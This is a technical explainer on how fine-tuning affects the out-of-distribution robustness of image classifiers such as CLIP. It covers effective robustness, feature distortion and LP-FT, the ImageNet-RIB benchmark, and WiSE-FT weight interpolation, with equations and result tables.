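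Effective robustness is only meaningful if standard models follow a clear trend, and on some datasets they don't. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose shifted test set comes from a different hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93, consistent with their theoretical model.

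Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, with ten random starts and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with slightly higher ID accuracy were less accurate on images from the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the team trained more sets of classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range and showed the decline clearly, along with another region where both accuracies rose together.

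Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies had not seen this pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends merged into a vertical band. Studies that compare many architectures, each at the end of its training, would miss the pattern too. Four of five more datasets showed it to varying degrees, including research papers from different years and pictures of birds whose usual backgrounds had been swapped. With the birds, if water in the background predicts the class in the training pictures but misleads in the test pictures, a model that relies more on the water gains accuracy on the training pictures and loses it on the test pictures.

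Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features (features that carry no useful information about the class) can be enough to turn the correlation negative. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions. ImageNet has some wrong labels too, but standard models trained on it still show a roughly linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

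None of these cases comes from the shifted ImageNet sets. For models trained only on ImageNet, the finding that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rises with ID accuracy is among the best established in this field. Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rises with ID accuracy, but the trend has a bend. For the fine-tuned model in the opening example, however, ID accuracy rose while accuracy on ImageNet-R fell, which is an inverse relation on an ImageNet shift. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because they compared separately trained models, while the example follows one model through further training, much as Teney and colleagues did. Choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy is therefore sensible when the two accuracies rise together, but can pick a poor checkpoint for shifted images when they don't.

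A single OOD accuracy can also hide groups of pictures on which a model fails. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used published results for 22 training methods to study tests that score a model by its accuracy on its worst group instead of its average accuracy. The tests often disagreed, and the best method on one was the second worst on another. On ImageNetBG, which uses ImageNet pictures to study the influence of backgrounds, ordinary training produced almost equal accuracy across groups, so no group was clearly the worst. The paper did not examine ImageNet-R, where average accuracy could stay the same while accuracy rose on paintings and fell on toys.

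## How fine-tuning loses robustness

### Where the robustness comes from

Before any fine-tuning, CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five differences between CLIP and those classifiers that might explain the smaller drop: the number of training images, the kind of images, the text that comes with them, the class descriptions used at test time, and CLIP's matching rule, called the contrastive loss.

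To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images and their text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model had roughly the same OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

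They also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-like images but removing nearly all the text. They pre-trained a network on the images in YFCC-15M without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M with captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

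The other candidates explained robustness no better than text did. Varying the class descriptions in more than a hundred ways changed accuracy substantially, but it raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images with their smaller training sets, so the remaining candidate is the kind of images.

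The evidence against text as the cause of the robustness is strong, because the comparison used identical images. The evidence that the kind of images is the cause rests partly on ruling out other explanations, and on models with less than 40% ID accuracy. Fang and colleagues also measured effective robustness against ImageNet alone, so Shi and colleagues' objection applies. Some of the apparent advantage of web images may come from using an ID test poorly suited to models trained on them.

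### Similar pictures in the web data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on drawings simply because it saw nearly the same ones in training. The web collection LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training images. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION data rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with nothing similar in the collection to as much as 69% on sketches with a duplicate there.

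Sketches that have many similar images on the web may also be easier for other reasons, so the team retrained CLIP without the similar images. They started from 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training images, and measured similarity by comparing image features from another CLIP model. For each test image, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was closer still. The remaining data was therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

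| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% | 23.3% |
| Without those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 22.7% |
| Without those close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 59.6% | 69.5% | 46.9% | 23.4% |

Removing 8.3 million close matches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same in-distribution accuracy would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP kept about 30 points of its 36-point advantage over such a model. The close matches therefore account for about a seventh of that advantage.

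Images that closely resemble test images explain less than drawings as a whole do, however. The deletions removed a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every drawing, because it is unclear what counts as one. A photograph may show a tattoo, or an object with a small sketch on it. The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), used LAION images sorted into natural pictures and renditions. Training on a few renditions gave better results than training on a much larger number of natural images. But models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so they evidently learn something from ordinary photographs that also applies to renditions.

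For CLIP, "out of distribution" means unlike the fine-tuning data, not unlike everything the model has seen. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch mostly test whether a model fine-tuned on photographs can still recognise kinds of picture it learned in pre-training. A drop in accuracy on these sets is therefore better described as forgetting than as a failure to generalise to new kinds of picture. This is less true of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. For these sets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference between how similar the test images are to their nearest images in LAION and to their nearest images in ImageNet.

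### How a new last layer can distort features

Fine-tuning often gives the model a new last layer, called the head, that turns the features into scores for the new classes. The head starts with random weights or zeros, so its first predictions have large errors. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that fine-tuning loses robustness because it trains this poor head and the features at the same time.

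They prove it for a very simple network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Training reduces the squared error (vᵀBx − y)² by small steps. A step of size η on one training example changes the features by

ΔB = −2η (vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ

The update ΔB changes the features in an input direction u by ΔB·u, which is proportional to xᵀu. If u is orthogonal to every training example, xᵀu is always zero, so fine-tuning changes features only in the directions the training data covers. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change distortion. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

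A hypothetical example has two input values, x₁ and x₂, and a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the correct answer and the ideal head is v = 1. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ = 0.

| Method | b₁ | b₂ | v | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
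| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct prediction is 1 in both columns. When v starts at zero, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The predictions on the training examples are now correct, but b₂ has not changed, and a head of 0.79 is too small to bring its product with b₂ to 1. When v starts at 1, there is no error, so nothing changes.

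The general theorem assumes that the true relation is linear, y = v*ᵀB*x, and that the pre-trained features B₀ are within a distance ε of the ideal ones, apart from a rotation. There are k features. The training examples leave more than k input directions uncovered, the OOD data extends into every direction, and the training steps are infinitely small. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning,

√L ≥ √s · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

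Here L is the average squared error on OOD data, and s measures how much of that data lies in its least common direction. The factor c measures the overlap between the pre-trained features and the directions missing from the training data. It lies between 0 and 1 and must be above zero. The vector w = B*ᵀv* contains the weights of the true relation. The bound depends on the starting head v₀ through φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, which is zero for a perfect head. Because the bound holds throughout training, stopping early does not remove the error.

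A linear probe does not change B₀. As ε approaches zero, its OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On ID data, full fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct imperfect features.

The requirement of good features is strict. With 100 features, a head that starts at zero and a w of length one, the first term in the brackets is at most 0.025. If ε is larger than that, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any loss.

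### Training the last layer first

If a bad starting head causes the distortion, a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the head alone first, as in a linear probe, and then fine-tune all the weights, a method they call LP-FT. They prove that LP-FT has no OOD error when the features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

They tested it on ten shifted test sets, four of them from the ImageNet family. For those four they used CLIP ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32.

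| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 46.4% | 45.7% |

The linear probe was less accurate than full fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2, the set closest to ImageNet, but 6 to 18 points more accurate on the other three. LP-FT matched or exceeded both methods on all four sets. It averaged about 60.6% across them, compared with 48.1% for full fine-tuning and 58.1% for the linear probe. LP-FT and full fine-tuning had the same ID accuracy, 81.7%, so LP-FT's advantage of about 12.5 points over full fine-tuning is entirely a gain in effective robustness.

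Results on other data fit the theorem's conditions. In a test on animal species missing from the training data, the linear probe beat full fine-tuning with a good pre-trained network but lost with a weaker one, 66% to 71%. Full fine-tuning also won on CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10, by 92.3% to 82.7%. Even with its stopping point and learning rate chosen using OOD data, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% over the ten sets, against 67.1% for linear probes chosen the same way.

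The ImageNet comparison is limited, though, because Kumar and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also chose the learning rate, which is the size of the training steps, from a different set of values for each method. They tried 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, and 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT. They report that the results did not depend much on this choice. Still, they did not try full fine-tuning at the two lowest rates, and smaller steps alone might have preserved some of the features.

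### Robustness over the course of fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked effective robustness during training. Models pre-trained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by convergence. Effective robustness was higher when the dataset was larger or more diverse, or contained harder examples. Models with effective robustness correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they differed from ordinary classifiers in more than accuracy.

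A model can lose effective robustness even if its OOD accuracy doesn't fall. In Kumar and colleagues' description of the same study, ID accuracy keeps rising while OOD accuracy levels off. Under the hypothetical baseline from the previous section, if a model's ID accuracy rises from 76% to 80% while its OOD accuracy stays at 65%, its effective robustness falls from 1.9 points to −2.9. The opening example came close to this pattern on ImageNet-Sketch, but not on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A.

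Stopping fine-tuning early can preserve some effective robustness, but it leaves ID accuracy lower than full fine-tuning would. On ImageNet-Sketch in the opening example, stopping early would have raised OOD accuracy by less than a point, unless some intermediate checkpoint had higher OOD accuracy than the models at both the start and end of fine-tuning.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate

How much robustness a model loses also depends on training settings. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, whose method WiSE-FT averages pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, found that small changes in these settings, especially the learning rate, can shift OOD accuracy in ways that can't be seen from ID accuracy. Someone who picks the learning rate by ID accuracy, as most people do, may therefore pick a model with poor OOD accuracy without noticing.

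Two fine-tuned versions of the same model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, can differ widely in robustness. The version Kumar and colleagues trained scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 40.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started the experiments in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* from another version, which scored 65.9% and 50.9%. Its ID accuracy was also higher, but only by 3.6 points. The two versions probably differ in more than the learning rate, and the teams may have scored the 200 classes of ImageNet-R differently. Even so, a figure for how much robustness CLIP loses in "full fine-tuning" applies only to the training recipe used, and a new method can look impressive if the fine-tuning it is compared with used a poor recipe.

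### ImageNet-RIB

Most studies fine-tune on ImageNet and test on the shifted sets. Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), that also uses the shifted sets for training. It has eight of them: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and two sets of computer-made cartoons and drawings. They fine-tune a model on one set, test it on the other seven, and repeat this until every set has had its turn. (Training on ObjectNet goes against the restrictions on its use, which they acknowledge.) If A_pre(j) is the accuracy on set j before fine-tuning and A_i(j) the accuracy after fine-tuning on set i, the score for set i is

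RI_i = (1/7) · Σ_{j≠i} [ A_i(j) − A_pre(j) ]

This is the average change in OOD accuracy, or relative robustness. The mean of the eight scores is the mRI.

In the main experiments, all models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they started with a trained classification head. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16, grouped by the data originally used for pre-training. ImageNet-21K has 14 million images and LAION-2B has two billion. AugReg is a training recipe that uses data augmentation and other measures against overfitting.

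| Pre-training data | Average accuracy on the eight sets before | mRI, full fine-tuning | mRI, linear probe | mRI, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AugReg | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

The model with the highest accuracy before fine-tuning ended at 23.4%, far below the 44.0% of the model trained only on ImageNet. Its higher starting accuracy cannot fully explain the drop, since the ImageNet-21K model started only a few points lower and lost 5.5 points. Among CLIP ViT-B/32 models with a zero-shot head and no earlier fine-tuning on ImageNet, the loss grew with the size of the pre-training set, from 7.3 points for 100 million LAION images to 23.8 for 400 million and 33.0 for two billion.

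Hwang and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. The CLIP models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model but still lost robustness early on, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. The loss also occurred without unusual styles in the fine-tuning data. When the team fine-tuned on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 68.8% to 36.3%, while the ImageNet model's rose by 2.9 points.

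When a LAION-2B model was fine-tuned on subsets of ImageNet's training images, it lost more accuracy, both ID and OOD, on smaller subsets. This limits how far the benchmark's results apply to fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, which has over a million training images. The same pre-trained models had already been fine-tuned on all of ImageNet once and still averaged more than 60% on the eight sets.

The training recipe mattered at least as much. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW, an optimiser that scales the steps for each weight separately, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. OpenAI's data and LAION-2B were still the two least robust choices for ViT-B/16. Models pre-trained on very large web collections therefore seem to need gentler fine-tuning, especially when there is little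 data, but these results don't support the general claim that larger pre-training makes fine-tuned models fragile.

Part of the measured loss may also come from missing classes. Fine-tuning a model on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R doesn't reward it for predicting the other 800. Hwang and colleagues cite work by Mai and colleagues, who found that accuracy on absent classes falls largely because their scores become too low relative to those of the other classes, while the features stay useful. Missing classes can't explain the collapse after training on the validation photographs, which cover all 1,000 classes.

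### Where the distortion account falls short

Fine-tuning can make a model less robust even when its starting head is good, though a bad head may well make the damage worse. In ImageNet-RIB, the LAION-2B model's head was already 85.5% accurate on ImageNet before the model was fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation images, but the model still lost about 30 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. LP-FT reduced the benchmark's average drop in accuracy by only one point, which is unsurprising if the heads were already good.

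The linear probe's small loss of 2.0 points is consistent with Kumar and colleagues, who expected its advantage over full fine-tuning to grow as pre-trained features improve. But any explanation in which changing the features causes the harm would also predict a small loss for the linear probe.

The theorem also leaves out the learning rate. It describes infinitely small steps, so it cannot explain why one recipe loses 38 points and another 5 from the same starting weights. The changes measured in real networks also differ from the linear picture, in which features outside the training directions do not change. In the animal experiment, full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images 0.0167 on average and those of ID images 0.0188, a difference of only about a tenth. On satellite photographs, the OOD features moved further than the ID ones. LP-FT moved both far less, by a factor of 17 or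 more in the animal experiment, so it preserves features in general, whether or not uneven movement causes the loss.

Linear probing does not always beat full fine-tuning on shifted data either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains, none of them the ImageNet sets. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%, with the other methods close to full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues could reply that the pre-trained features were not good enough for those domains. They may be right, but nobody can calculate how far a real network's features are from the ideal ones, because the ideal features are unknown. Without an independent measure of feature quality, the same reply could be made to any unfavourable result.

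*FACT* (2026), a framework for choosing which images to label for fine-tuning, still uses the linear argument to recommend linear probing in most such cases. It acknowledges that the analysis is a simplification and adds tests on deep networks.

The collapse in ImageNet-RIB remains unexplained. Hwang and colleagues compared features before and after fine-tuning and found an especially large change in one layer of ViT-B/16's sixth transformer block. When they froze that layer in the LAION-2B model and fine-tuned the rest, the average loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

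## Interpolating between pre-trained and fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning a model produces a second set of weights for the same network. The pre-trained weights are usually more robust, and the fine-tuned weights more accurate on ImageNet. LP-FT tries to improve the fine-tuned weights by changing how fine-tuning begins. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduces WiSE-FT, which leaves fine-tuning unchanged and interpolates between the two sets of weights afterwards.

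### The algorithm

The first step turns the zero-shot classifier into an ordinary last layer. For each class, the average features of 80 short descriptions become one column of a matrix W₀. If V₀ stands for the weights of the image part and g(x, V₀) for the features of image x, the class scores are

f(x, θ₀) = g(x, V₀)ᵀ W₀

where θ₀ = (V₀, W₀) is the full set of pre-trained weights. The second step is ordinary full fine-tuning on ImageNet, starting from θ₀ and ending at θ₁. The third step averages the two sets, weight by weight:

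θ_α = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

The mixing coefficient α is 0 for the zero-shot model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.25.

The result is a single network the same size as either original, so it takes no more compute to run. Trying another α requires averaging and testing again, but no training. The method needs a pre-trained model that can already classify, because θ₀ must include a last layer for the right classes.

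### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An older way to combine two classifiers is to run both on each image and average their scores. WiSE-FT does exactly the same thing if fine-tuning trained only the last layer. The image part is then identical in both models, and

g(x, V₀)ᵀ [(1 − α)·W₀ + α·W₁] = (1 − α)·g(x, V₀)ᵀW₀ + α·g(x, V₀)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' scores.

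The equality no longer holds once several layers have changed, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. For example, suppose a hypothetical network computes v·b·x, and fine-tuning raises both weights from 1 to 2. For x = 1, the outputs before and after fine-tuning are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, while the averaged weights of 1.5 give 2.25. In general, the two results differ by α(1 − α)(v₁ − v₀)(b₁ − b₀)·x. This difference contains the product of the two weight changes, so it shrinks quickly as they get smaller. If fine-tuning raises both weights only to 1.1, the difference is 0.0025.

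Wortsman and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the network's output is a linear function of its weights along the whole line from θ₀ to θ₁, then

f(θ_α) = f(θ₀) + α·∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)·f(θ₀) + α·f(θ₁)

Real fine-tuning does not satisfy this condition exactly. In tests, averaging weights and averaging outputs gave different results, though both had a good balance of ID and OOD accuracy. Averaging outputs takes twice the computation.

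### Results on the five shifted sets

The main experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, a much larger model than the ViT-B/32 in the opening example. The interpolated model in the table has α = 0.5 and comes from full fine-tuning.

| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Interpolated | Gain over zero-shot | Gain over linear probe | Gain over full fine-tuning |
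|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% | +10.2 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% | +9.0 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% | +0.4 | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% | +3.8 | +6.0 | +6.8 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% | +2.0 | +3.9 | +7.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% | +2.2 | +3.8 | +14.5 |
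| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% | +3.5 | +4.3 | +8.3 |

Interpolation gave higher accuracy than full fine-tuning on every set. The gain was smallest on ImageNet-V2 and largest on ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had lowered accuracy the most. ID accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the OOD gain is effective robustness.

The gains over the zero-shot model follow a different pattern. The largest, nine points, is on ImageNet-V2, and the smallest, 0.4 points, is on ImageNet-R. The interpolated model's ID accuracy is also ten points higher than the zero-shot model's. At the rate Recht and colleagues measured, an ordinary model would gain about 11 points on ImageNet-V2 from such an increase. The interpolated model therefore has lower effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 than the zero-shot model, despite its much higher accuracy there.

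Wortsman and colleagues summarise their results as a gain of 4 to 6 points over prior work and 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model. The table shows that "prior work" here means the linear probe. The gains over full fine-tuning range from under 3 points to over 14. The 1-point gain over the zero-shot model assumes an α chosen specifically for ImageNet-R, which gives 90.3% on that set.

At α = 0.5, this interpolated model is at least as accurate as the zero-shot model on all five sets, although the comparison on ObjectNet is close. The zero-shot classifier in the table uses ImageNet's class names. Using ObjectNet's own names for the same classes raises zero-shot accuracy by 2.3 points, slightly more than the 2.0 points that interpolation adds.

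Other interpolated models score below their zero-shot versions on shifted test sets. The clearest case is BASIC-L, a stronger model that was also pre-trained on images with text. At α = 0.5 it scored 94.5% on ImageNet-R, 73.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 83.2% on ImageNet-A, while its zero-shot version scored 95.7%, 76.2% and 85.7%. CLIP also fell below its zero-shot score on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames. A linear probe lowered its score from 95.8% to 66.5%, and interpolation raised it only to 89.7%.

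WiSE-FT can be roughly compared with LP-FT on the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, which Kumar and colleagues used to test LP-FT. At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT matches LP-FT's ID accuracy of 81.7% and averages 64.4% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, against about 60.6% for LP-FT. LP-FT has the larger gain over its own full fine-tuning baseline, 12.5 points against 9.5 for WiSE-FT, because Kumar and colleagues' baseline was almost seven points less accurate on these sets than Wortsman and colleagues' baseline. The two teams may also have scored ImageNet-R differently.

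### Whether gentler fine-tuning would do as well

A lower learning rate also keeps the weights closer to the pre-trained ones, so interpolation might only be reversing the harm done by aggressive fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16. Raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 improved ID accuracy by five points but lowered OOD accuracy by eight. Between 0.000003 and 0.00003, ID accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, while OOD accuracy differed by up to eight.

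They then varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the stopping point and other settings one at a time, and compared the resulting models with the curve that WiSE-FT traces as α goes from 0 to 1. None of these settings produced a model above that curve. Gentler training helped, but interpolation after fairly aggressive training gave equal or better combinations of ID and OOD accuracy.

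The only other method to reach the curve also averages weights. It keeps a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, in which recent steps count more. In one run, this average was less than 2 units from the WiSE-FT line in Euclidean distance, while the zero-shot and fine-tuned models were 120 units apart. A model saved after one pass over the data was 8 units from the line, so stopping early also gives a model fairly near the line, but with a worse balance of ID and OOD accuracy.

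### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for anyone who knows nothing about the shift in advance. Their results for ViT-L/14 show how much worse the model would have performed with other values.

| Test set | α = 0.25 | α = 0.35 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.65 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 77.5% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
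| ImageNet-R | 90.3% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.6% | 65.0% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| ObjectNet | 72.1% | 72.0% | 71.1% | 69.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 77.1% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 75.5% | 74.1% |

Lowering the interpolation coefficient from 0.5 to 0.35 raises average OOD accuracy by half a point and lowers ID accuracy by 1.1 points. Lowering it further to 0.25 reduces ID accuracy by another 1.5 points and also slightly reduces the OOD average. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 adds only 0.3 points of ID accuracy and lowers the OOD average by 1.4 points. Accuracy changes little enough around 0.5 that a moderately wrong coefficient does little harm.

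The best α also depends on the test set. Accuracy peaks at α = 0.5 on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, and between 0.2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R. Wortsman and colleagues also report results for an "optimal α", the best value for each column of their tables. These results are upper limits, because finding the optimal α requires labelled images from the shifted set.

They repeated the experiment with other pre-trained models. Like CLIP, ALIGN and the two BASIC models learned from images paired with text. The ViT-H/14 learned from the labelled images of JFT-300M. Its zero-shot classifier reuses the JFT labels that correspond to ImageNet classes, which cover 973 of the 1,000 classes. The OOD figures in the table are averages over the same five test sets.

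| Model | OOD, zero-shot | OOD, full fine-tuning | OOD, α = 0.5 | Change in ID accuracy against full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | α with the highest OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 65.3% | 69.8% | 72.1% | −2.5 | 0.60–0.70 |
| ALIGN | 74.6% | 75.0% | 78.4% | −1.9 | 0.45–0.55 |
| BASIC-M | 74.5% | 73.2% | 77.3% | −0.6 | 0.45 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | +0.4 | 0.40 |
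| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% | +0.6 | 0.35 |
| BASIC-L | 84.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% | +0.4 | 0.10–0.20 |

The best α falls steadily as the zero-shot model's lead over the fine-tuned model grows. The best mix is closer to the fine-tuned weights when fine-tuning improves OOD accuracy, as with the JFT model, and close to the zero-shot weights when fine-tuning greatly reduces it, as with BASIC-L. For BASIC-L, α = 0.15 would have raised the OOD average from 83.4% to 85.0% and lowered ID accuracy by 0.6 points. This pattern comes from only six models with different training recipes, but experiments with few training images support it. With one labelled image per class, the zero-shot model beat the linear probe and a small α worked best, while larger values of α worked better with more images.

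The fifth column also shows that interpolation can reduce ID accuracy. It did not do so for either CLIP model or BASIC-L, but the JFT model and ALIGN lost about two points at α = 0.5. A user who wants to keep those two models' ID accuracy has to accept a smaller OOD gain. At α = 0.8, the JFT model's ID accuracy was within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning, and its OOD average was still 2.2 points higher.

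### Why the average does not collapse

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. Swapping two units inside a network, together with all their connections, leaves its predictions unchanged. But an equal average of the network and its swapped copy makes the two units identical, so whatever distinguished them is lost. Nothing ensures that two networks trained separately from random weights have their units in the same order. Wortsman and colleagues cite Frankle and colleagues (2020), who found that the average of two such networks does no better than random guessing.

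When two networks share part of their training, however, accuracy can stay high along the whole straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found it between two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. WiSE-FT instead interpolates between the pre-trained model and a fine-tuned version of it.

The usual definition assumes that the two ends are about equally accurate, which is not the case here. Wortsman and colleagues therefore use a different yardstick. Flipping a weighted coin for each image, and using the fine-tuned model with probability α and the zero-shot model otherwise, gives an expected accuracy of

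(1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁)

At every α tested, the interpolated ViT-L/14 was at least as accurate on ImageNet and all five shifted test sets as choosing the pre-trained or fine-tuned model at random for each image, with probabilities equal to their interpolation weights. On ImageNet-A, for example, choosing either model with equal probability would give about 71.5% accuracy, while the interpolated model scored 79.9%.

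Connectivity explains why the averaged model still works as a classifier, but not why it can outperform both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Neyshabur and colleagues conjecture that points between two solutions lie nearer the centre of a low-error region, but Wortsman and colleagues treat the region's shape, and the link between ID and OOD error within it, as open problems.

### Different errors on different images

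An average of two classifiers can beat both of them only if they make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues checked whether a zero-shot model and a linear probe do, since averaging the weights of linear probes is equivalent to averaging their outputs. They found many images, on ImageNet and on the shifted sets, that only one of the two models classified correctly, whereas two probes trained on the same data hardly differ.

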